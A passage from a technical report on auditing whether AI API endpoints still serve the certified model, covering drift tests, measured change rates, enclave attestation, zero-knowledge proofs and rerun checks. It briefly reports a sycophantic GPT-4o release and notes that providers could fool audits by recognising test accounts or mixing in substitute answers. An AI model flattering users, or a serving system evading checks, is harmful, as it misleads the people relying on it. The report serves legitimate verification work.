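To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can use a permutation test. The tester pools all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250, recalculates *D*, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give a *D* of 6 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003 and chance is a poor explanation. The tester doesn't need a theory of how the model's answers vary, because the random splits show how much *D* varies by chance.

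With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median power of 77.4 percent. It also detected a model after one short round of training on programming examples more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test caught quantized versions of three smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. The reason for the gap isn't clear, but a tester shouldn't count on the higher figure.

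In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed. The 11 included all of Perplexity's endpoints, one of which was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but checking an endpoint every hour would mean paying for thousands of answers a day.

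### Logprob tracking

A sampled answer shows which tokens the model picked but not how probable each one was. If an update raised the probability of one token from 50 to 51 percent, the ministry would need about 39,000 answers per round to detect the change from text, by the sample-size formula for the refusal test. Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show such a shift almost directly.

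The method of Chauvin and colleagues, logprob tracking, is about as simple as a test can be. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logprobs of the top candidates, typically between 5 and 20 of them. They fluctuate from request to request, again because of rounding, so the tester repeats the request and averages each token's logprob. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the tester fills in the lowest logprob on that list. The statistic is the average change per token:

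*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the average logprobs of token *i* at the earlier and later dates. If there are three tokens and their averages move by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, *S* is 0.10. A permutation test then shows how often random splits of the pooled responses give an *S* at least this large.

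Sending a model the letter "x" can reveal an update that has nothing to do with that letter, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, which slightly affects its response to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest gave results only about 1 percentage point better than the shortest.

The comparison used 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning them, adding noise or setting some weights to zero. Each method's score is how often it rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, a quiz of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. The margins of error for logprob tracking and the quiz overlap, so the lead over the quiz is uncertain. Logprob tracking is also much cheaper.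 At GPT-4.1 prices, sending each method's prompts hourly for a year costs $0.14 for logprob tracking, $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the quiz.

Logprob tracking was also far more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the change when Chauvin and colleagues removed about one weight in 1,000. The quiz did so only when they removed one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when they removed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary training does.

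### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for the many APIs that don't return logprobs. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

The model gives each candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With two serious candidates, the probability of the leading one is

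*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>)

where *g* is its lead in score and *T* is the temperature. If the two are tied, *g* is 0 and each comes up half the time. Now suppose an update raises one token's score by just 0.01. At temperature 1 its probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73 percent, and at 0.001 to 99.995 percent. A prompt that used to give two different answers now gives only one.

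On an ordinary prompt the same update leaves no trace. If one token leads by 2 points, the model picks it practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. The theorem behind B3IT makes this exact. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise for a small change in the weights falls to zero if one token leads, and grows without limit if two or more are tied. (There are exceptions for a few very special changes, which an update is unlikely to match.)

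Exact ties are common, even though in theory they should almost never occur. This is probably because computers round the scores and busy servers add a little noise. B3IT uses this imprecision, which makes other tests harder.

The tester first sends many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one first token, called border inputs. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. For each later check, Chauvin and colleagues send five border inputs three times each. If a border input normally splits evenly between two tokens, an unchanged model will still give three identical replies a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five such inputs at once is about 1 in 1,000.

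On a larger set of altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, between 73 and 78 percent had at least one border input, depending on how long the search lasted and whether it included models that reason first. B3IT couldn't work on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

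Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this search by using the same prompts for every model. Their Stability Monitor collects 800 very short answers per check, converts them into lists of numbers and measures how much the lists have changed. In the laboratory, it detected a new model version, quantization and different serving software at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

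### When the tester has the weights

Ministries and hospitals often reach open-weight models through a hosting company, and a tester with suitable hardware can run a local copy of the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare the API with this copy. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and, typically, 100 from the local copy. The tester then uses the copy to score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens each token stood. If the API's answer scores higher than 93 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.93.

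If the models are the same, each rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the host has substituted another model, that model's answers will tend to be unusual compared with the copy's, and the ranks will bunch together. A standard test of uniformity measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. Because the method uses ordinary questions and sends each one only once, the host has little chance of recognising an audit.

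Such comparisons can be misleading because honest hosts also run a model with different settings. They may change the temperature, discourage repetition or add a system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The tester uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each returned answer is, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the answers as a whole look normal. This removes most of the effect of an unusual but honest setting, which shifts the whole batch, but answers from a substitute model still stand out individually. The tester counts these answers and compares the total with what honest configurations produce.

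In tests on 26 honest endpoints, API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits. When hosts secretly sent 10 percent of requests to another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. In one case, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the change. When the company adjusted the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest variations, neither detected any 10 percent substitution. The company adapted these rival tests itself, so the comparison may favor its own product. Still, a test that treats every honest difference as fraud is no use to a regulator.

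A related check can show whether a reseller is serving the closed model it claims to sell. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the reseller's API with the developer's official one, using questions about obscure facts that the model reliably answers the same way, even if wrongly. Other models are less likely to repeat the same mistakes. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test, with no false alarms in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints in the field. A ministry could use it to check a local company that sells access to GPT-6 Astra, but not to check OpenAI itself.

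| Method | Compares the endpoint with | Needs from the API | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Its own past or a trusted copy | Text | $146 a year, hourly |
| Logprob tracking | Its own past | Logprobs | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| B3IT | Its own past | First token, at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Stability Monitor | Its own past | Text | 800 very short answers per check |
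| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy | Text | One answer per prompt, plus about 100 local ones |
| API-TAIL | A trusted copy | Text | Under $0.16 per audit, plus local computing |
| KBF | The official API | Text | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra |

### Measured rates of change

The best evidence of how often providers change something still comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour. They tracked each endpoint for less than three months on average, for a combined 42.8 years of observation.

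| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
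| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so most of the table describes hosting companies rather than the developers whose closed models dominate the market. The exceptions include Grok 4 at xAI and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's own endpoints showed no change, so GPT-4o may have been less stable for testers who used it through Azure than for those who used it through OpenAI.

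Using B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues sent border inputs to 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found that 8 changed persistently. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the table. They had chosen cheap endpoints, which may be less stable, and counted changes by a different rule, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. One of the eight changes is confirmed in Together AI's changelog: on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

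Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025. Nearly every check of the host DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. In December they detected a change at another host, Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### OpenAI's unstable codes and stable answers

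Logprob tracking detected no changes in OpenAI's models, but Ristea and Mavroudis collected dozens of system_fingerprint codes for each model name. Both studies included the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Logprob tracking detected no change in it between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis received 129 different codes for it in two months of 2026. The periods don't overlap, so both findings could be true even if changes in the codes did reflect changes in the answers.

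The codes that OpenAI's API returns with its answers probably don't track model updates. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a code can change when the company adjusts only the numerical settings of its servers. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a test of whether the code predicts the answers. In one day, the API returned 19 different codes. Pairs of answers with the same code agreed at a rate of 0.854, and pairs with different codes at 0.884, so a matching code did not make agreement more likely.

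The number of changes Chauvin and colleagues found also depends on how they counted them. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. If OpenAI spreads requests over many configurations at once, both groups contain a similar mixture and their averages hardly differ. They also reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The laboratory version of the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the field version would have missed most changes that small.

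The two results are therefore compatible, but neither rules out small updates to the weights. A tester also can't rely on unchanged labels. In another run described in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, 22 of 100 identical requests returned a different ranking at a later date, although the model name and all other visible information were the same.

### False alarms

Chauvin and colleagues set such a strict threshold because hourly testing produces a lot of false alarms. At the 1 percent level, a test wrongly reports a change in 1 percent of the checks in which nothing has changed. A year has 8,760 hours, so one perfectly stable endpoint would produce about 88 false alarms:

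8,760 × 0.01 = 87.6

Monitoring 189 endpoints would produce more than 16,000 alarms a year, or about 45 a day. If the ministry reran its medical test after each one, its doctors would have no time for other work.

The ministry could demand stronger evidence from each test. To expect only one false alarm in ten years, it would need a significance level of about 1 in 88,000. A permutation test would then need at least that many random splits, and the ministry would miss more real changes. Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what the providers had done, so nobody knows how many of their 37 suspected changes were false alarms, though their threshold probably kept the number low.

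A better approach is to let evidence build up from one check to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form:

*τ* = the first time *t* at which *W*<sub>*t*</sub> > *b*

*W*<sub>*t*</sub> is a running measure of the evidence for a change, *b* is the threshold, and *τ* is the time of the alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before the tester notices a real change.

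Stability Monitor works this way, with a measure that behaves like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets at every check that the endpoint has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If nothing has changed, the chance of turning that dollar into 100 is at most 1 percent, no matter how many bets the gambler makes. If the alarm is set at 100 dollars, the ministry could check every hour for years and have at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. The drawback is delay, as with the small temperature change that took 18 checks to detect.

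### How long a certificate would last

The field results also allow a rough estimate of how long a certificate stays tied to the system that the ministry tested. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is

*P*(no change) = *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

At the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, a one-year certificate would have a probability of *e*<sup>−0.86</sup>, or about 42 percent, of expiring before the endpoint first changed. A six-month certificate would have a 65 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, the certificate would have to expire after about six weeks.

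These figures don't transfer to every provider. At Fireworks' rate, an endpoint has an 11 percent chance of going a year without a change. At xAI's, the chance is about 70 percent, though that rests on a single observed change. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes, but 6.9 endpoint-years is too little observation to show that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 0.43 changes a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time, and an endpoint would have a 65 percent chance of going a year without a change. Even 0.43 may be too low an upper limit, because OpenAI's 19 endpoints probably share much of their hardware and software, so one upgrade could affect many of them at once.

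The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but a company may well make several in the week after a launch. It also covers only changes large enough to show in the response to "x", and leaves out a new filter or system prompt in the app. The 42 percent is the chance that the ministry never has to ask whether a change matters, and a certificate may still be right after a change.

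### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods can show whether a change is harmful. Parasail replaced a broken machine, while Together AI switched to another Mistral model, yet both changes showed up as a shift in the answers. One alarm at the host Chutes probably came from a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The size of the shift is only a rough guide to its effect. Gao and colleagues found that the distance they measured between two endpoints explained about 39 percent of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed on a programming test.

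Chauvin and colleagues recommend logprob tracking as a cheap trigger for more thorough checks. In the ministry's case, that would be the medical test.

If no alarm comes, the ministry still can't assume that the chatbot is as safe as before. A new filter that blocks questions about overdoses would probably not block the letter "x". A provider could also make answers shorter without changing the first token. The ministry could reduce this risk by running Model Equality Testing on 25 of its own medical prompts, perhaps once a month. Gao and colleagues designed the test to let users apply it to any task they care about.

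Few of the methods work on a consumer app, which typically doesn't provide logprobs or let the user set the temperature. Staff could run a text-only test by typing prompts into the app by hand, but Model Equality Testing would take about 250 separate conversations per round. The app may also remember earlier conversations or give different accounts different versions, and either could cause a positive result.

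Even APIs offer only limited access to logprobs, and providers can withdraw it. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 working endpoints through the gateway OpenRouter, and 23 percent returned logprobs. A March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues listed none for Anthropic, Mistral or Amazon's Bedrock. Providers have commercial reasons to limit access. After researchers showed they could reconstruct a model's full internal scores through a related API feature, several large providers removed or restricted that feature. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ended single-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

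These tests assume that the provider doesn't try to deceive the tester. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to recognise, and the provider could keep serving it the old model or a stored response. Chauvin and colleagues think this unlikely, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A provider could also hide a substitution by mixing the new model's answers with the old one's. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 percent of a large model's answers with those of a quantized version, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

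Testers can make deception harder by using several accounts and new, ordinary-looking questions that they don't publish. KBF's questions are easy to replace for this reason, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not secure against a reseller that recognises them all. A government that seriously suspects fraud would need evidence that the provider can't fake, such as attestation by the hardware that runs the model.

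## Technical proof of which model gave an answer

Customers who use a model over an API can't hash its files, but the provider could have the computer running the model hash them and sign the result in a way the provider can't easily forge. The provider could also prove mathematically that specific weights produced an answer, or give someone else a record of the model's internal calculations to check.

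### Sealed hardware that signs its answers

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that runs programs in encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter them while they run. Companies often use enclaves to keep their data private from a cloud provider, but a tester would use one to make sure a provider serves a particular version of its model.

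The method relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. Each chip contains a private key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. If the ministry's provider used an enclave, the steps would be:

1. Before the January test, the provider publishes hashes of the weights, the settings and the software around them. The ministry writes them on its certificate.
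2. The provider starts the software inside the enclave, and the chip hashes what it loads.
3. The enclave creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the enclave's public key.
4. The enclave signs each answer together with the question.
5. The ministry, or software on a user's phone, checks both signatures and compares the hashes with the certificate.

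The chip and the enclave therefore sign different things:

report = sign<sub>chip</sub>(*h*, *k*)

receipt = sign<sub>enclave</sub>(question, answer)

Here *h* stands for the hashes and *k* for the enclave's public key. An answer passes if the chip is genuine, *h* matches the certificate and *k* verifies the receipt. If the provider changes anything that *h* covers, *h* no longer matches the certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that this makes a name refer to the same thing by design, whereas a version name depends on the provider keeping a promise.

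The ministry doesn't need to see the weights of a secret model. Cai and colleagues explain that it is enough to confirm that the model's name always corresponds to the same hash. But in their design the program that runs the model has to be open source, because a hash of unknown software shows only that the software hasn't changed. Providers may be reluctant to publish that program, since they compete on how cheaply they can run their models.

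Ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights, because the chip takes its measurements when the enclave starts and the server loads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested access to AI models, describes a way to check them. Its software splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in stages until a single 32-byte "root hash" remains. The chip's report covers this root hash. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error if it doesn't match. This makes loading the weights about 80 percent slower on fast disks, but the model runs at full speed once it is in the GPU's memory.

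A provider can bind other parts of the served system in the same way. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a check on the server's configuration file, and its *Simple Attestation Architecture* adds that the server routing requests also runs in an enclave. A system prompt or filter could also go inside an enclave, but the provider decides what to include.

Sealing a model takes fairly little computing power. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the enclave. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 percent. The wait for the first token grew by 9 to 16 percent. This was one small model on one chip, and Ristea and Mavroudis expect the main costs of a large service to be hardware, engineering and key management.

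### Services that already offer attestation

Cohere sells attested inference under the name Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, every response comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check. The measurements cover the firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and container policy (the rules on which programs may run), as well as the GPU's firmware and driver. The page doesn't list the model's weights among them, so a tester would have to ask how Cohere ties the weights to the certificate. Anyone can rebuild the software from its published source code and confirm that the measurements match.

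Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the green shield in its app, because nothing ties that display to the connection they are using. The reliable check is the one the customer's own software runs before sending any data. For some chips, the software sends a new random number that the hardware's evidence must include, so that old evidence can't be reused. A "certified" badge in a public chatbot's app would be worth little unless the user's device made a similar check.

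Cohere's attested service is limited to fairly small models. Cohere's *Supported Models* says that each one runs on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and that larger models will come later. The list includes a small Cohere coding model and open-weight models from families such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has set out design principles for running models in enclaves in its *Confidential Inference Paper*. The paper mainly concerns keeping the model confidential while it runs, but the signed document it describes could also support a certificate.

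Customers who use an enclave still have to trust AMD or Intel for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU, and some of the firmware is closed source. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists threats that Cohere can't fully eliminate, including attacks that infer secrets from timing and attacks by someone with deep physical access to the machine. Physical access matters more to a ministry than to an ordinary customer because the ministry wants to check the provider, which may own the machines.

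Offering attestation is also easier than doing it properly. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that tests several attested services every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, only one of its 22 entries passed the automated checks. Some of the failures were timeouts or missing models, which aren't evidence of cheating. Tinfoil had a good overall grade even though the automated check received no attestation from it that day.

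Other problems were more serious. Phala's models on the service RedPill started from a development version of the operating system, which included a script that let the operator log in with full control. The chip had measured this script correctly, so the attestation was valid, but an operator with that access could interfere with the model afterwards. At another service, NEAR AI, a customer's program compared the name of the model in use with the name it had requested. On May 5, 2026, this check showed that the service was supplying a Qwen model in place of DeepSeek-V3.1 without notice. Both problems were found only because somebody checked more than the claim that the service was attested.

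Tying attestation to individual answers takes a separate step. Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes signing every result with a key made inside the enclave, but each company has its own format. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), an individual proposal rather than an adopted internet standard, would create a common receipt, signed by the enclave, containing the model's identity, hashes of the request and response, and a link to the hardware's report. A nurse could keep the receipt for a dangerous answer, and a tester in another country could verify it later without asking the provider.

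### An audit inside the enclave

Running the test in an enclave helps when the provider and the auditor don't want to show each other their secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a working version they built in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The provider encrypts its weights, the auditor encrypts its questions and grading program, and both send them to an enclave whose software they have checked. The enclave runs the test, signs a single result together with hashes of the model, questions and grading program, and publishes this in a public log.

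When somebody later uses the model, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result. The ministry could keep its 500 prompts secret from the provider, so the provider couldn't train a model on them. But the ministry's doctors couldn't see the answers to grade them, so they would need either an automatic grader inside the enclave or the provider's permission to take the answers out.

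The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, because the Amazon enclaves it used didn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same processor type cost $2.61 without an enclave, and a GPU cost $0.12. Running the model in the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as running it on the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the difference to about five times, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest that it could be much smaller.

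The prototype is far too slow for serving the public, but the ministry could still use it for an audit. If the audit's 500 answers averaged 300 tokens, they would take about 23 hours and cost less than $9.

Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model's weights to 4 bits. Their design lets an enclave certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, so that a provider can audit the compressed model and serve the full one. But on a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the full model scored 58.9 percent. A certificate that treated the two as equivalent would again certify one system using evidence from another.

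### Zero-knowledge proofs

A ministry that doesn't want to rely on chip makers could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. It then proves that the weights behind this commitment produced a given output from a given input. In *NanoZK* (2026), the checker compares the commitment with the model's announced identity and then verifies a separate proof for each layer. Each proof is only a few kilobytes, and several computers can work on different layers at once.

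Producing the proofs is slow because the provider has to add cryptography to almost every step of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. The times below come from different hardware and cover somewhat different work, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

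| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens of context | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens of context | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 0.125 billion weights | 512 tokens | 15.7 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 130.6 seconds |

The newest figures are a large improvement. In early 2025, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an older system would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas *zkLLMPoT* handles 512 tokens together. Its proving time also grows more slowly than the model does, with 104 times as many weights taking only 8.3 times as long. Still, a 13-billion-weight model is small by current standards,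 and none of these works reports a time for a model like GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

At 130.6 seconds each, proofs for the ministry's 500 answers would take about 18 hours. Nobody could prove every answer in a service with millions of users at that speed, but the provider could prove a random sample. Suppose it commits to all its answers first and learns afterwards which ones the ministry will check. If it used the wrong model for a share *f* of them, and every wrong answer fails the check, the chance of catching it with *n* checks is

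*P*(caught) = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 300 checks, the ministry would have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that used a different model for 1 percent of its answers.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster method that checks only a sample of the calculation behind each answer. The provider commits to all the internal values that the model computed. The checker picks one output value at random, verifies it from the values and weights that fed into it, then picks one of those inputs and repeats the process back to the first layer. A substantially different model should leave inconsistencies along most such paths. The method cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds, but the provider has to disclose some of the model's values. The guarantee is also weaker because it covers only models that behave very differently, so a slightly retrained model might pass.

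### Checking the model's internal values

Other methods have the checker run the model again. This is much faster than writing the answer, because a model writes one token at a time, but a checker who already has the whole answer can put it through the model in a single pass. Different computers round numbers differently even when they run the same model, so the checker has to tell rounding errors from a changed model.

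TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, relies on the fact that rounding affects small numbers more than large ones. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes these values and counts how many differ in size from the recorded ones. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. When they added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, every run produced at least 67 mismatches. TOPLOC also caught every substituted model in their tests, and checking took about 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-weight model.

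Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. A provider could also pass the check by having a cheaper model write the answer and then running the right model over the text to produce matching values, though it would lose much of the saving.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this loophole by checking how the model chose each token. If the provider and the checker use the same seed for their random choices, they add the same random amount *g* to each candidate token's score *ℓ*, scaled by the temperature *T*, and pick the highest total:

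*z* = *ℓ* + *T* × *g*

For each token, the checker measures how far the total score of the provider's choice falls below that of its own. If both chose the same token, the gap is zero, as it was for over 98 percent of tokens in honest runs. If the totals are 8.31 and 8.30, rounding probably caused the different choice, but if they are 8.3 and 5.1, the provider probably did something different from the checker.

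The method could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the method couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models. A second version compares compressed internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

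Karvonen and colleagues' token method lets a tester check any host of an open-weight model today using only the host's answers, provided they are generated at temperature zero, where there is no random choice to synchronise. Checking a closed model requires a copy of the weights, which most national testers will never get. A provider might let one trusted institute hold a copy and check answers on behalf of others.

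### What each method binds

| Method | Layers it can bind | Whom the tester must trust | Cost | What the provider reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with signed answers | Any layer that the provider puts inside and the chip measures, including prompt, filters and routing | Chip makers, and whoever inspected the software | About 3% less output in one GPU test, plus engineering | Hashes, and usually the serving software |
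| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and calculation; other layers need their own proofs | Nobody beyond the mathematics and its software | Seconds to minutes per proof, on small models | Almost nothing |
| Sampled cryptographic checks | Weights, if the substitute behaves very differently | The same, plus a statistical assumption | Milliseconds | Some internal values |
| TOPLOC | Weights, precision and larger prompt changes | Whoever holds the checking copy | 8 bytes per token and a rerun | All the weights, to the checker |
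| Token check with a shared seed | Weights, precision, prompt and sampling | Whoever holds the checking copy | A rerun | All the weights, to the checker |

The two methods that rerun the model can verify the prompt only if the checker knows what the full prompt should be. If the provider keeps part of it secret, the checker can't recompute the answer and would mistake an honest service for an altered one.

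Enclaves are the most promising option for a national certificate because they can cover the whole served system without exposing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect trade secrets better, but even if proofs for very large models were fast, the provider would still have to prove separately which filter and router it had used. Content hashes like Replicate's require much less computation, but the customer has to trust the host to report them truthfully.

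### An unchanged model can still be unsafe

Attestation can prove that a running model is the one that was tested, but it can't detect faults the tests missed. If OpenAI had run the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 in an enclave, every signature would have been valid, and users could have confirmed that they were getting the model that had passed OpenAI's tests. Similarly, if the ministry's 500 questions don't reveal that the chatbot gives in to worried parents, attestation won't reveal it either.

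Software can also malfunction without changing. For example, a fault that appears only when a server is busy doesn't alter any hash. An enclave can prove which search program the chatbot ran, but not that the web pages it found were accurate.

A proof that covers only the weights can miss many more changes. When somebody changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025, a hash of its weights would presumably have stayed the same, as would a hash of Fable 5's weights when Anthropic loosened its biology filter. An app can also send its system prompt to an attested server as part of each request, and the server then treats it as ordinary input. A receipt would include the prompt in the hash of the request, but users couldn't check that hash without knowing the hidden text.

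The enclave should therefore cover the other layers too, with a separate hash for each. The ministry could then ignore a new driver, rerun its 50 automatic checks after a software update, and repeat the full test when the weights, system prompt or medical filter changed.

### What the ministry would have to ask for

The ministry certified an app that people use on their phones, so attestation on the API alone wouldn't be enough. It would have to ask the provider to:

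- run the app's model, system prompt, filters and router in enclaves, and let independent experts inspect the software
- publish a dated hash for each layer, and keep to the certified values or announce the change
- attach a signed receipt to every answer, in the app as well as the API
- build the check into the app on the user's device, in code that outsiders can inspect
- let the ministry run its private test against the same hashes that the app uses.

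All five need the provider's consent, because only the provider can move its service into enclaves or decide what the chip measures. A contract or law could require the provider to cooperate, but a ministry in a small market may lack the influence to insist. Once the receipts exist, the ministry, a hospital or a foreign tester can each verify them on its own.

Even if the provider refuses to rebuild its app, it could agree to something smaller. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which a developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's own data centre. The developer keeps control of the weights, the customer controls the inputs, outputs and logs, and both can verify that the model runs in the approved environment. The ministry could offer its clinics a certified chatbot this way, or it could use an open-weight model on an attested service without the developer's agreement. In either case,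 the nurse could check her clinic's chatbot against the certificate, but she still could not verify the app on her patients' phones.

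## Contract terms on notice, fixed versions and the right to test

A ministry that pays for a service can ask for promises that the provider doesn't make to the public, such as a warning before the model changes and time to test the new one, but most customers don't get them. The large providers sell under standard terms that they won't negotiate, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition's members sell to the US government, often using other companies' models. It reports that the providers refuse extra duties that come from a customer's regulators and don't give individual customers written assurances of compliance. It also reports that its members often learn of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition was arguing against having to obtain such promises,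 so it had a reason to say they couldn't be obtained. But its account fits the companies' public documentation, in which they promise little beyond fixed weights and notice of retirement.

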